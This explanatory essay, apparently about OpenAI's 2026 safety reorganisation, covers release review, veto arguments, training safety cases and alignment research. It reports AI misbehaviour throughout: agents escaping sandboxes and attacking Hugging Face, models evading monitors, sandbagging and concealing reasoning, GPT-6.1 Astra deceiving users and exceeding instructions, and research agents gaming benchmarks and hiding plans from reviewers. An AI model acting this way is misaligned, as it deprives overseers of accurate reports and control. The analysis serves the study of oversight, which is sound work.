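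Several people with safety jobs left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Heidecke and Achiam announced their departures in the same week of July. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and chaired SAG in April 2025, also left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics and reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, left in August after less than a year.

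Press accounts have sometimes inflated the titles. The clearest example is David Robinson, who left around the start of October. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of the Safety Systems team, but according to Zeff's report, Heidecke held that job from 2024 and Jain took over from him. Robinson may have led a smaller team within the group. More specifically, Business Insider, as cited by Mint, says he worked on safety transparency and helped to produce system cards, the reports in which OpenAI describes a model's tests and risks. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* credits him with the reports for 12 launches.

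Robinson's job before he left was to explain to the public the work of the people who build safeguards and run tests. He didn't manage them, which was the job of the head of Safety Systems. He was still well placed to see how launches went, and in an essay for The Atlantic he wrote that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. If he is right, moving the safety teams back out of research would help less than the teams' defenders hope.

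Madry's case is similar. He had led Preparedness at OpenAI but gave up that role almost two years before he left the company in May 2026. When he announced his return on 19 October, headlines nonetheless called him OpenAI's former head of safety. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he will work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on the risks of increasingly capable AI. La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026) reports that Pachocki described the subject as the pace of progress and how it should influence strategy. Neither man said that Madry would run Preparedness again or that Jain's teams would report to him.

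### Earlier influence or less power to delay?

Chen justified the merger to staff by saying that OpenAI was training models much faster, that release cycles had shortened greatly and that safety had become harder to coordinate as a result. In a statement to Wired, he added that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Suppose researchers plan to train a coding agent by rewarding it when its program passes a set of checks. A safety engineer at the planning meeting could notice that the agent can earn the reward by editing the checks, and the team could lock the file that afternoon. A reviewer who first sees the model three months later could only report that it has learned to cheat. Fixing it may then require another training run, which is hard to ask for when a launch date is set. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just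 quit* makes the same general point, that a team brought in at the end finds many of the important decisions already made. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them.

The critics worry mainly about disagreements between the safety engineer and the researchers. Under the new structure, Jain takes a dispute to Glaese, and then to Chen. Both are also responsible for research, so a delay would set back their own work. If safety had its own line to the chief executive, he would hear from both sides separately. He might still choose to launch, since he is also responsible for revenue, but he would know that he was overruling the safety team.

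They also worry that no single team now sees all of a model's risks together. For example, the cybersecurity leader might find a model just short of the threshold for cyberattacks, while the self-improvement leader finds it just short of the threshold for autonomous research. Each would report that the model is below the threshold. But a model that can both break into systems and work for days without help may be more dangerous than either report suggests, so someone has to consider the two findings together.

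OpenAI's statement partly addresses this, because Jain receives both reports and SAG can also examine them. Given that, the claim in TNW's original article that the teams shipping the product make the decision looks too strong. But if Safety Systems still builds the misuse safeguards, Jain would be partly judging her own work, because she would combine the evidence about a model's dangers while also being responsible for the filters meant to contain them.

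Having separate safety teams also did not guarantee that employees could see all of a company's safety work. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so "siloed" that the employee could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

In much of the argument, Chen and the critics are talking about different functions. Chen's case for embedding is strongest for people who help design a model, and the critics' case for independence is strongest for people who decide whether it is dangerous. Faster releases strengthen both cases, because they leave less time to fix a bad design at the end and put more deadlines on whoever assesses the risk. The merger moved both kinds of work under the same executive, so one side's argument doesn't refute the other's.

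### What a moved reporting line can show

The reporting on OpenAI establishes who moved, when, and whom they now report to. The claim that the company became less safe as a result is an inference, and the timing of some of the evidence doesn't support it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week as Chen's memo and said that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models, but its engineers had trained it under the old structure. The attack on Hugging Face came in the same month, too soon for a new reporting line to be a likely cause.

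The events after July are also ambiguous. In August, TNW proposed a test of whether OpenAI would announce its next pause itself or somebody else would discover it. The new structure passed that test once, in September, when OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. But the company had just been through a public scandal over its agents, and executives under that much scrutiny might have delayed Astra regardless of whom the safety staff reported to.

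The departures are also hard to interpret, because leaders outside safety left too. Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by August, including the heads of revenue and operations. An unnamed source told Axios that the exits were an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders, but a company's allies have an incentive to say this before a stock market listing. Showing that safety leaders left at an unusual rate would require knowing how many of OpenAI's senior staff worked on safety to begin with.

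OpenAI has also merged teams unrelated to safety into larger groups. In late 2026 it broke up its robotics team, sending the research to Chen and the applied work to Brockman, as Ryan reported in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. This makes it more plausible that the company merges specialist teams out of general habit rather than particular hostility to safety. Merging can still affect safety teams differently, because a robotics team rarely has to tell the rest of the company to stop and so loses little of that power when it joins a larger group.

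Better evidence would come from records of how often safety staff requested a delay, and how often they got one, before and after July 2026. If requests fell, the staff might be fixing problems earlier, as Chen hopes, or they might have learned that asking was pointless. To tell which, someone would have to check whether the models reaching the final review had fewer faults.

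## Who should judge whether a model is safe to release?

Before a frontier model launches, testers measure what it can do and how well its safeguards hold up, advisers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and an executive decides whether to release it. The executive also has to consider revenue, competitors and promises to customers. Those concerns are a proper part of the executive's job, but they can do damage if they influence the testers and advisers.

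### What each task needs

Measuring a model's capabilities benefits the most from embedding. When OpenAI's staff tested Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 100%. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so the staff built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. An outsider could also have built the private test, but someone who knows what went into the training data is more likely to doubt the first result.

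Sometimes outsiders cannot run the test. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it wanted to test whether a malicious actor could retrain them to reach High capability in biology or cyberattacks. Few organizations outside the main developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company therefore ran them itself and spent several weeks taking outside assessors through its methods and results. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

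Testers need their time protected. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to draw them out. Testers are therefore likely to find more the longer they look. If a launch cuts testing short, a tester may report a reassuringly low score only because she ran out of time. Reporting to a different manager would help her only if that manager could give her more time.

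Some measurement failures do not depend on who employs the tester. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. An independent tester using the same monitors would be just as likely to miss this.

Independence matters most in judging whether a model is safe to release. Before a launch, OpenAI has to find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its 2025 framework doesn't quantify that phrase. In one set of tests, OpenAI's staff tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks. It refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on how many of the remaining requests the filters and account checks would catch, and on how much harm one success could do. Honest engineers could disagree about this, and an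 engineer responsible for delivering the launch has a reason to conclude that the rate is high enough.

The release decision cannot be independent, because the chief executive makes it and also answers for the schedule and the revenue. But a company can make sure that the chief executive hears the safety judgement before anyone softens it, and that the record names the chief executive if he overrules it.

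### From test to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, powerful agents that only its employees will use, and major changes to existing models. In doubtful cases, the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies. For each automated test, staff set in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. SAG can accept the results or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability. It can also seek an independent expert's opinion but does not have to.

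If the model has crossed a threshold, SAG assesses the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI wants SAG's proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible for a committee that wants its advice followed, but it makes the launch schedule part of a judgement about risk.

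Competition can also affect the judgement, because SAG considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first assess that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Of these conditions, an assessor under commercial pressure would most easily convince herself that the first had been met.

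The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to launch and accepts whatever risk remains. He can decide without SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". He or his designee also appoints SAG's members and chair and decides whether to renew their one-year terms.

So SAG sees the evidence but has few of the other properties of independence. The chief executive appoints the members who advise him, and unlike the board's SSC, they cannot overturn his decision. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, which gives him some reason not to ignore the recommendation lightly.

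OpenAI has since added to these rules in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI says there that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. Staff also document why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what could foreseeably make that reasoning fail. Later reviewers can then check whether any of those conditions has occurred.

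In August 2026, OpenAI promised to extend the 2025 framework to cover training as well as deployment. Under the 2025 rules, SAG receives a report on every covered model before deployment, but when OpenAI described the process in November, it wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG. If the new wording reflects a new practice, consulting SAG has become optional, although one verb in a blog post is weak evidence of that.

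### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its staff describe the dangers of its models, and the protections against them, in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose job is to ensure the company follows the policy, are responsible for the final judgement. Outside reviewers, including SecureBio, examine some of the reports.

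Anthropic's officer takes part in the decision, while SAG only advises the person who makes it. If both signatures are necessary, he can hold up a launch by withholding his. But he is an executive of the company whose models he judges, so the outside reviewers are the only people in the process whose jobs don't depend on the company's success. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 policy also provided for escalating high-risk cases to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

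Under Google DeepMind's 2025 rules, staff drew up a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, a test result that signals an approaching danger. They submitted the plan for approval to corporate bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The wording doesn't specify which of these bodies had to approve the plan, so even if the review was thorough, an outsider couldn't tell afterwards whose objection would have stopped a release.

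### When the launch came first

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The Financial Times reported a similar complaint in April 2025. Some people testing OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week, whereas testers had spent six months on GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. In the framework it published that month, the company explained that it relied on automated evaluations because it was releasing better models more often than before.

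A shorter test is not always worse, because a computer can ask a model ten thousand questions overnight, which would take a human tester months. But automation cannot easily replace an expert who spends two weeks following up an odd answer. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

The complaint may still apply. MindStudio, a software vendor, says on its blog that Apollo Research had roughly three days to test Astra. The blog is a weak source for an important claim, but if it is right, OpenAI gave outside testers very little time with the first model it had rated Critical.

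In April 2025, OpenAI also released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew it within days. By OpenAI's account, its automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

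No deadline seems to have forced that mistake. The testers noticed the problem in time and reported it, so the testing worked at least in part. The judgement failed because nobody had a test for flattery, and doubts without numbers behind them counted for less than a rise in user satisfaction. SAG's process would not necessarily have helped, since the framework covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The people who judge other kinds of harm can also be responsible for how much customers like the product.

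David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework before he resigned in 2026, objects to the approach behind such decisions. According to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he wrote that OpenAI relies heavily on "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. That worked tolerably well with flattery, because OpenAI could withdraw the update. It would work much less well for a model that helped someone attack a power grid. OpenAI told CNA that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and in 2026 it did both.

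### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

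By then OpenAI was holding back other training because of the attack on Hugging Face. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It launched Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

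OpenAI took on burdens that a company concerned only with the launch date probably would have avoided. Monitoring alone took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work used, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The safeguards could also mistake customers' legitimate activity for an attack and halt it, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

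Whether OpenAI followed its own rules is less clear. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI halted only some of the work on Astra. One could defend this on the grounds that "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that Astra was Critical, or that the new security requirements already amounted to such a standard. But only three months earlier, OpenAI had said that when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, it errs on the side of treating it as if it has. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but in September it was still applying the 2025 thresholds.

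The evidence for release was also mixed. To see whether a model would repeat what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, staff gave it extremely hard hacking tasks that it could shortcut by breaking into the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there.

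A perfect record in a staged test is less reassuring if the model has become better at concealing its intentions, because it may have recognized the test. OpenAI replies that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when testers instructed it to, and that its alignment results were better overall. That may be right, but a person waiting to launch the model should not be the only one weighing these findings against each other.

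### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed on the shelf

Before the end of September, OpenAI had also dropped its plans to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the new model was more deceptive than Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools that might be unsafe. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview at length.

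Critics of July's merger feared that people in Jain's position would lose the power to delay a launch, but this launch did not happen. In August, Jain's superior, Mia Glaese, had been equally firm about training. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that teams could not proceed until their runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

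These cases show that safety staff inside research can find a serious problem, report it and see the company act. We can't tell from them whether the staff could have stopped a launch that their superiors wanted, because no report suggests that anyone senior argued for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

The company's leaders had other reasons to agree. An assistant that misreports its own work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, regardless of catastrophic risk. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also lost fairly little by shelving Astra, which was less than a month old, and it hoped to train later models from the same base. The company had just paused training after another agent escaped its restrictions, so a scandal over a deceptive model would have come at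 an especially bad time.

The flattery episode of 2025 is a better test of a safety team's influence because users were happy with the model and only the testers were worried. OpenAI launched it anyway. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the people who were worried had test results showing that the model was worse than its predecessor in two specific ways. This suggests that better measurement, which embedded researchers are good at providing, somewhat reduced the need for independence. If a risk can't yet be measured, testers would still be in the position they were in in 2025, with concerns but no test results to support them.

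Outsiders also hear mostly about models a company holds back. If OpenAI's staff objected to five other releases in 2026 and were overruled each time, the public might not know.

### Should anyone have a veto?

The argument for an independent veto is that it shifts the burden of proof to the launch team. Safety staff who can only advise have to convince an executive that a launch is dangerous. If a safety reviewer can refuse permission, the launch team has to convince her that it is safe, and her salary does not depend on her decision. A veto can also bring the benefits of embedding, because engineers who know that a reviewer can block their launch have a reason to show her the design months earlier.

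thezvi would like many veto points over the training, use and release of models, spread across several levels of the company. A small calculation with invented figures shows when this helps. Suppose that three people must all approve a launch, and that each of them would stop 60% of unsafe models and wrongly stop 10% of safe ones. If they make their mistakes independently, all three miss an unsafe model only 6.4% of the time (0.4³), though at least one of them wrongly stops 27.1% of safe models. But if they all rely on the same report and make the same mistakes, they miss 40%, exactly as one person would. Extra signatures are worth little unless the signatories have different evidence or different incentives.

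They might also pay less attention because each trusts the other two. If each then stops only 40% of unsafe models, all three miss 21.6% (0.6³), more than three times as many as before.

The main argument against giving a reviewer a veto is that it takes responsibility away from the people who own the risk. A launch team that expects the reviewer to catch its mistakes may focus on passing the review instead of on whether the model is safe. If something then goes wrong, the team can say that the reviewer approved the model, and the reviewer can reply that the team built it. Naval Reactors avoided this problem by holding its technical experts responsible for safety, and BP avoided it by leaving its operating managers accountable.

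Someone who can veto a release also has lopsided incentives. People would blame her for a disaster she allowed, but few would blame her for delaying a good model, so she may keep asking for one more test. Delay can also be dangerous. If someone had blocked Astra for six months, customers would have kept using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was easier to trick and, in the tests without safeguards, far more willing to attack forbidden targets.

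OpenAI's rule against filibusters prevents a committee from blocking a launch by never reaching a conclusion. But the rule goes further than it needs to. The company could give SAG a deadline and still forbid a launch until SAG has made its recommendation.

A veto that the chief executive can override would address many of the arguments on both sides. If the reviewer objected, the launch would stop unless the chief executive ordered it in writing and sent his reasons to the board. He would remain responsible for the decision, and the reviewer would no longer have to win an argument to stop a launch from going ahead by default. This would not restrain a chief executive who was determined to launch. The case for a veto he can't override is stronger for releases that nobody can reverse, such as published weights.

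### Safety cases before training continues

Reviews before launch come too late to prevent some harm, because models can escape their restrictions during training and testing, as they did in July and September. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training, built around alignment, containment and monitoring. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for this work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

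*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about whether to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, so a developer would also have to explain why a system was safe enough to train.

A safety case for a training run might include the claim that the model cannot reach the internet. To support it, researchers would take a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through the run, and have it attack the sandbox and the surrounding network. If it failed to get out, they could let the run continue. But the model keeps learning, so testing a copy from the second week provides little evidence of what the model will be capable of in the sixth. Someone has to decide how often to repeat the test and what result would stop the run. OpenAI recommends repeating these attacks with fresh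 checkpoints as training goes on. For the related problem of models recognizing when they are being tested, it recommends thresholds that block further progress.

The case also covers the training itself. Staff and AI agents would search the training data for tasks that reward cheating, and adjust the automated graders to penalize it. Those graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its reasoning from the monitors. OpenAI also wants a live monitor that can pause a run automatically and alert someone on call, and records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.

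Only people close to the training could write most of a safety case. An outside consultant would not know which of a thousand training tasks has a loophole. But people close to the work can easily start by assuming that the system is safe, as the Nimrod's assessors did. Researchers who have waited weeks for computing time may treat the safety case as paperwork that delays their run.

OpenAI's guidelines address this with written dissents and approval by senior leaders. Staff would hold a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the run has gone badly wrong and explain how. According to thezvi, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then have to approve the run. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, which makes sense because all three approvers on OpenAI's list belong to the organization that wants the run to go ahead, and they would probably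 be reading the same documents.

Written dissent also depends on people willing to write it. At about the time the guidelines appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter to the board, the SSC, SAG and another advisory council, they warned that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Even if OpenAI is right about the reasons, the dismissals may well have made other employees more hesitant to sign a dissent.

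By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and it had engaged outside assessors whose first work would complement them. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will examine four claims, including that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions and that the monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so. OpenAI's researchers are well placed to write such an argument, and Apollo has less reason to want it to succeed. Under the published terms, however, Apollo's findings cannot stop a training run.

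## Should alignment research sit with the teams that train the models?

Unlike release reviewers, who judge a model that somebody else has trained, alignment researchers try to change how the model turns out. They can only learn whether a training method works by training a model with it, which takes computing power, data and the goodwill of whoever runs the training. All three are easier to get from inside the training team.

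### Trying a method on a real model

Suppose a researcher thinks a model will lie less if it first practises admitting mistakes. She can test this cheaply on a small public model. But a frontier model goes on to weeks of reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks, which might erase the habit. To find out, she has to add her examples to a real training run and compare the result with a run without them. The manager of that run takes a risk if he agrees, since the examples might make the model worse at something customers pay for. He is more likely to agree if she has sat through his failed runs and her last three changes did no damage.

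*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) was a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Scheming means pursuing a hidden aim while pretending to cooperate. The researchers measured a simpler sign of it, covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of principles before acting, starting with a ban on covert action and strategic deception. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, across 26 evaluations that differed from the training. Covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Apollo specializes in tests for scheming, but it could not have retrained o3 without OpenAI, which keeps the model's weights private.

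The thirtyfold drop may overstate the improvement. The models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them. The researchers found that this suspicion reduced covert action, and that covert action rose without it. The study therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models behaving better because they thought they were being watched. Anthropic had a similar problem that month with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes speculated during staged scenarios that it was being tested. The company admitted that this "complicates our interpretation" of the results, according to Futurism's *Out of Alignment*.

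### Superalignment's missing compute

OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own name and leaders but had to ask executives for chips. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" for aligning AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human, then run it on a vast scale.

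*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work who said the team never got anything close to that share. OpenAI allocated compute every quarter, and when the team's researchers asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

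In a 2026 New Yorker article, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said that it received only 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained to Murati, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, but the company disputes this.

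OpenAI didn't comment to Kahn, but it did answer five senators who raised questions about its safety policies that summer. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team's.

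The original wording partly supports Kwon, because it assigned the compute to a problem and said that many teams would contribute. But the same announcement introduced the team and the 20% in a single sentence, so the researchers had good reason to expect most of the compute. The pledge was also hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the end. If it meant 5% each year and the company doubled its compute every year, the promised amount would equal 2.5% of the company's compute after one year and about 0.6% after three. The reported 1% to 2% might then have been close to what was promised, though still much less than the team thought it needed.

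The lack of a protected budget did more damage than the separation. Executives with other models to train could ration the team's chips, and after Sutskever fell out with the company's leadership in November 2023, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for more. One source told Kahn that the shortage had begun earlier. An embedded group avoids part of this problem because its experiments can share runs that the company is already paying for. But outsiders would find it harder to notice if the company neglected an embedded group. Journalists could report Superalignment's shortfall because it was a separate team with a stated compute allocation.

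### Researchers that run on one chip

Automated alignment researchers now exist for a narrow range of problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents worked on ten failures. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests).

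For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the model. The agents then shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

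The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(trained score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test where a perfect score is 1 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five tests, which penalizes a method that does poorly on one of them. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If the model doesn't improve on one test, the score is zero.

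The best methods reduced all ten failures. They beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

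That contest favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise an idea after seeing it fail, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. A better-matched test compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Since an agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers received $150, a developer has little reason to reserve this kind of search for people.

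It also has less reason to embed the search, because a university can manage half an hour on one chip. Applying the results to a frontier model requires access to the model. In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, the agent raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Outsiders couldn't have run this experiment, because they don't have access to an unfinished version of Opus.

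Automated search helps only with failures that somebody can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The developer would wrongly believe that it had aligned its next model.

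### Better scores without a better model

A research team that trains against its own tests can raise the score without improving the model. When Chen and colleagues let their agents work on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. For example, a model may learn to refuse harmful requests that come with a strange string of characters attached, but still answer the same requests inside a role-play.

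Luck can produce a good score too. Suppose 150 methods are all useless and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 150 errors is, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the "best" method will seem to improve the model by about 13 points. If someone tests the same model again, the expected improvement is zero.

Some of the agents tried to exploit this. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The true number may be higher, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and examined the suspicious cases. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique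 of Anthropic's published evidence about that model, raises a related concern about closely similar AI judges. It argues that some of Anthropic's reassurance goes further than the evidence, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

A human team can also overfit a model to its tests without cheating. Suppose it runs the tests every morning and keeps only the changes that improve the results. After a few months, the tests have shaped the model almost as much as the training data have, even though nobody put a test question into the data. Embedding increases this risk if the people who choose the changes also control the tests and have a launch date to meet.

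The 65% score for the Opus checkpoint warrants some caution because the agent was trying to raise the audit score itself. In the experiments on small models, the alignment audit was a final check that nobody had optimized for. Chen and colleagues did reject any method that made the Opus model more aware of tests, which rules out one way of gaming the audit.

### Tests and evidence the trainers can't use

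One remedy is for someone outside the training team to keep a test that the team never sees. In the small-model experiments, the operating system kept the hidden test out of the agents' reach. But Chen and colleagues used its results to choose among the leading methods, so they relied on the audit for a completely fresh test of the winner. Hidden tests become less useful over time because every score the owner reveals helps the trainers decide what to try next. To keep a test useful for longer, its owner should report results rarely, perhaps only as a pass or fail, and keep other tests in reserve.

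A competitor can own the alignment tests. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's models. OpenAI found, for example, that Claude 4 models were slightly better than its own o3 at following the right instructions when a developer's and a user's conflicted. Anthropic could hardly have trained Claude to pass tests that a rival kept in-house. Anthropic said it also cooperated because companies do much of this research internally and publish it late or never, so blind spots can develop.

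Developers can also employ people to challenge their colleagues' conclusions. Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose leader says in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that the company's safety policy requires internal review. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and published reviews by this team and by METR alongside its own findings. In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and let the stress-testing team read passages that it withheld from the public.

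An internal review team can easily ask colleagues how a method works, but it is still paid by the company it criticizes. Publishing its review alongside an outsider's helps, because readers can see whether the internal team was gentler.

Some evidence should not be used in training at all, especially the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers, but changes in training may undermine it. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can earn the same reward by no longer cheating or by continuing to cheat without mentioning it.

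This is why OpenAI's 2026 guidelines keep the reasoning hidden from graders. This rule is easy to break by accident, and in some training of recent OpenAI models, graders scored the reasoning anyway. OpenAI published an analysis of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis, following discussion with OpenAI staff. Finding such a mistake takes someone who can read the training code. But the company has an obvious interest in concluding that the mistake did no harm, so an outsider should check that conclusion.

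### Four teams and a hidden objective

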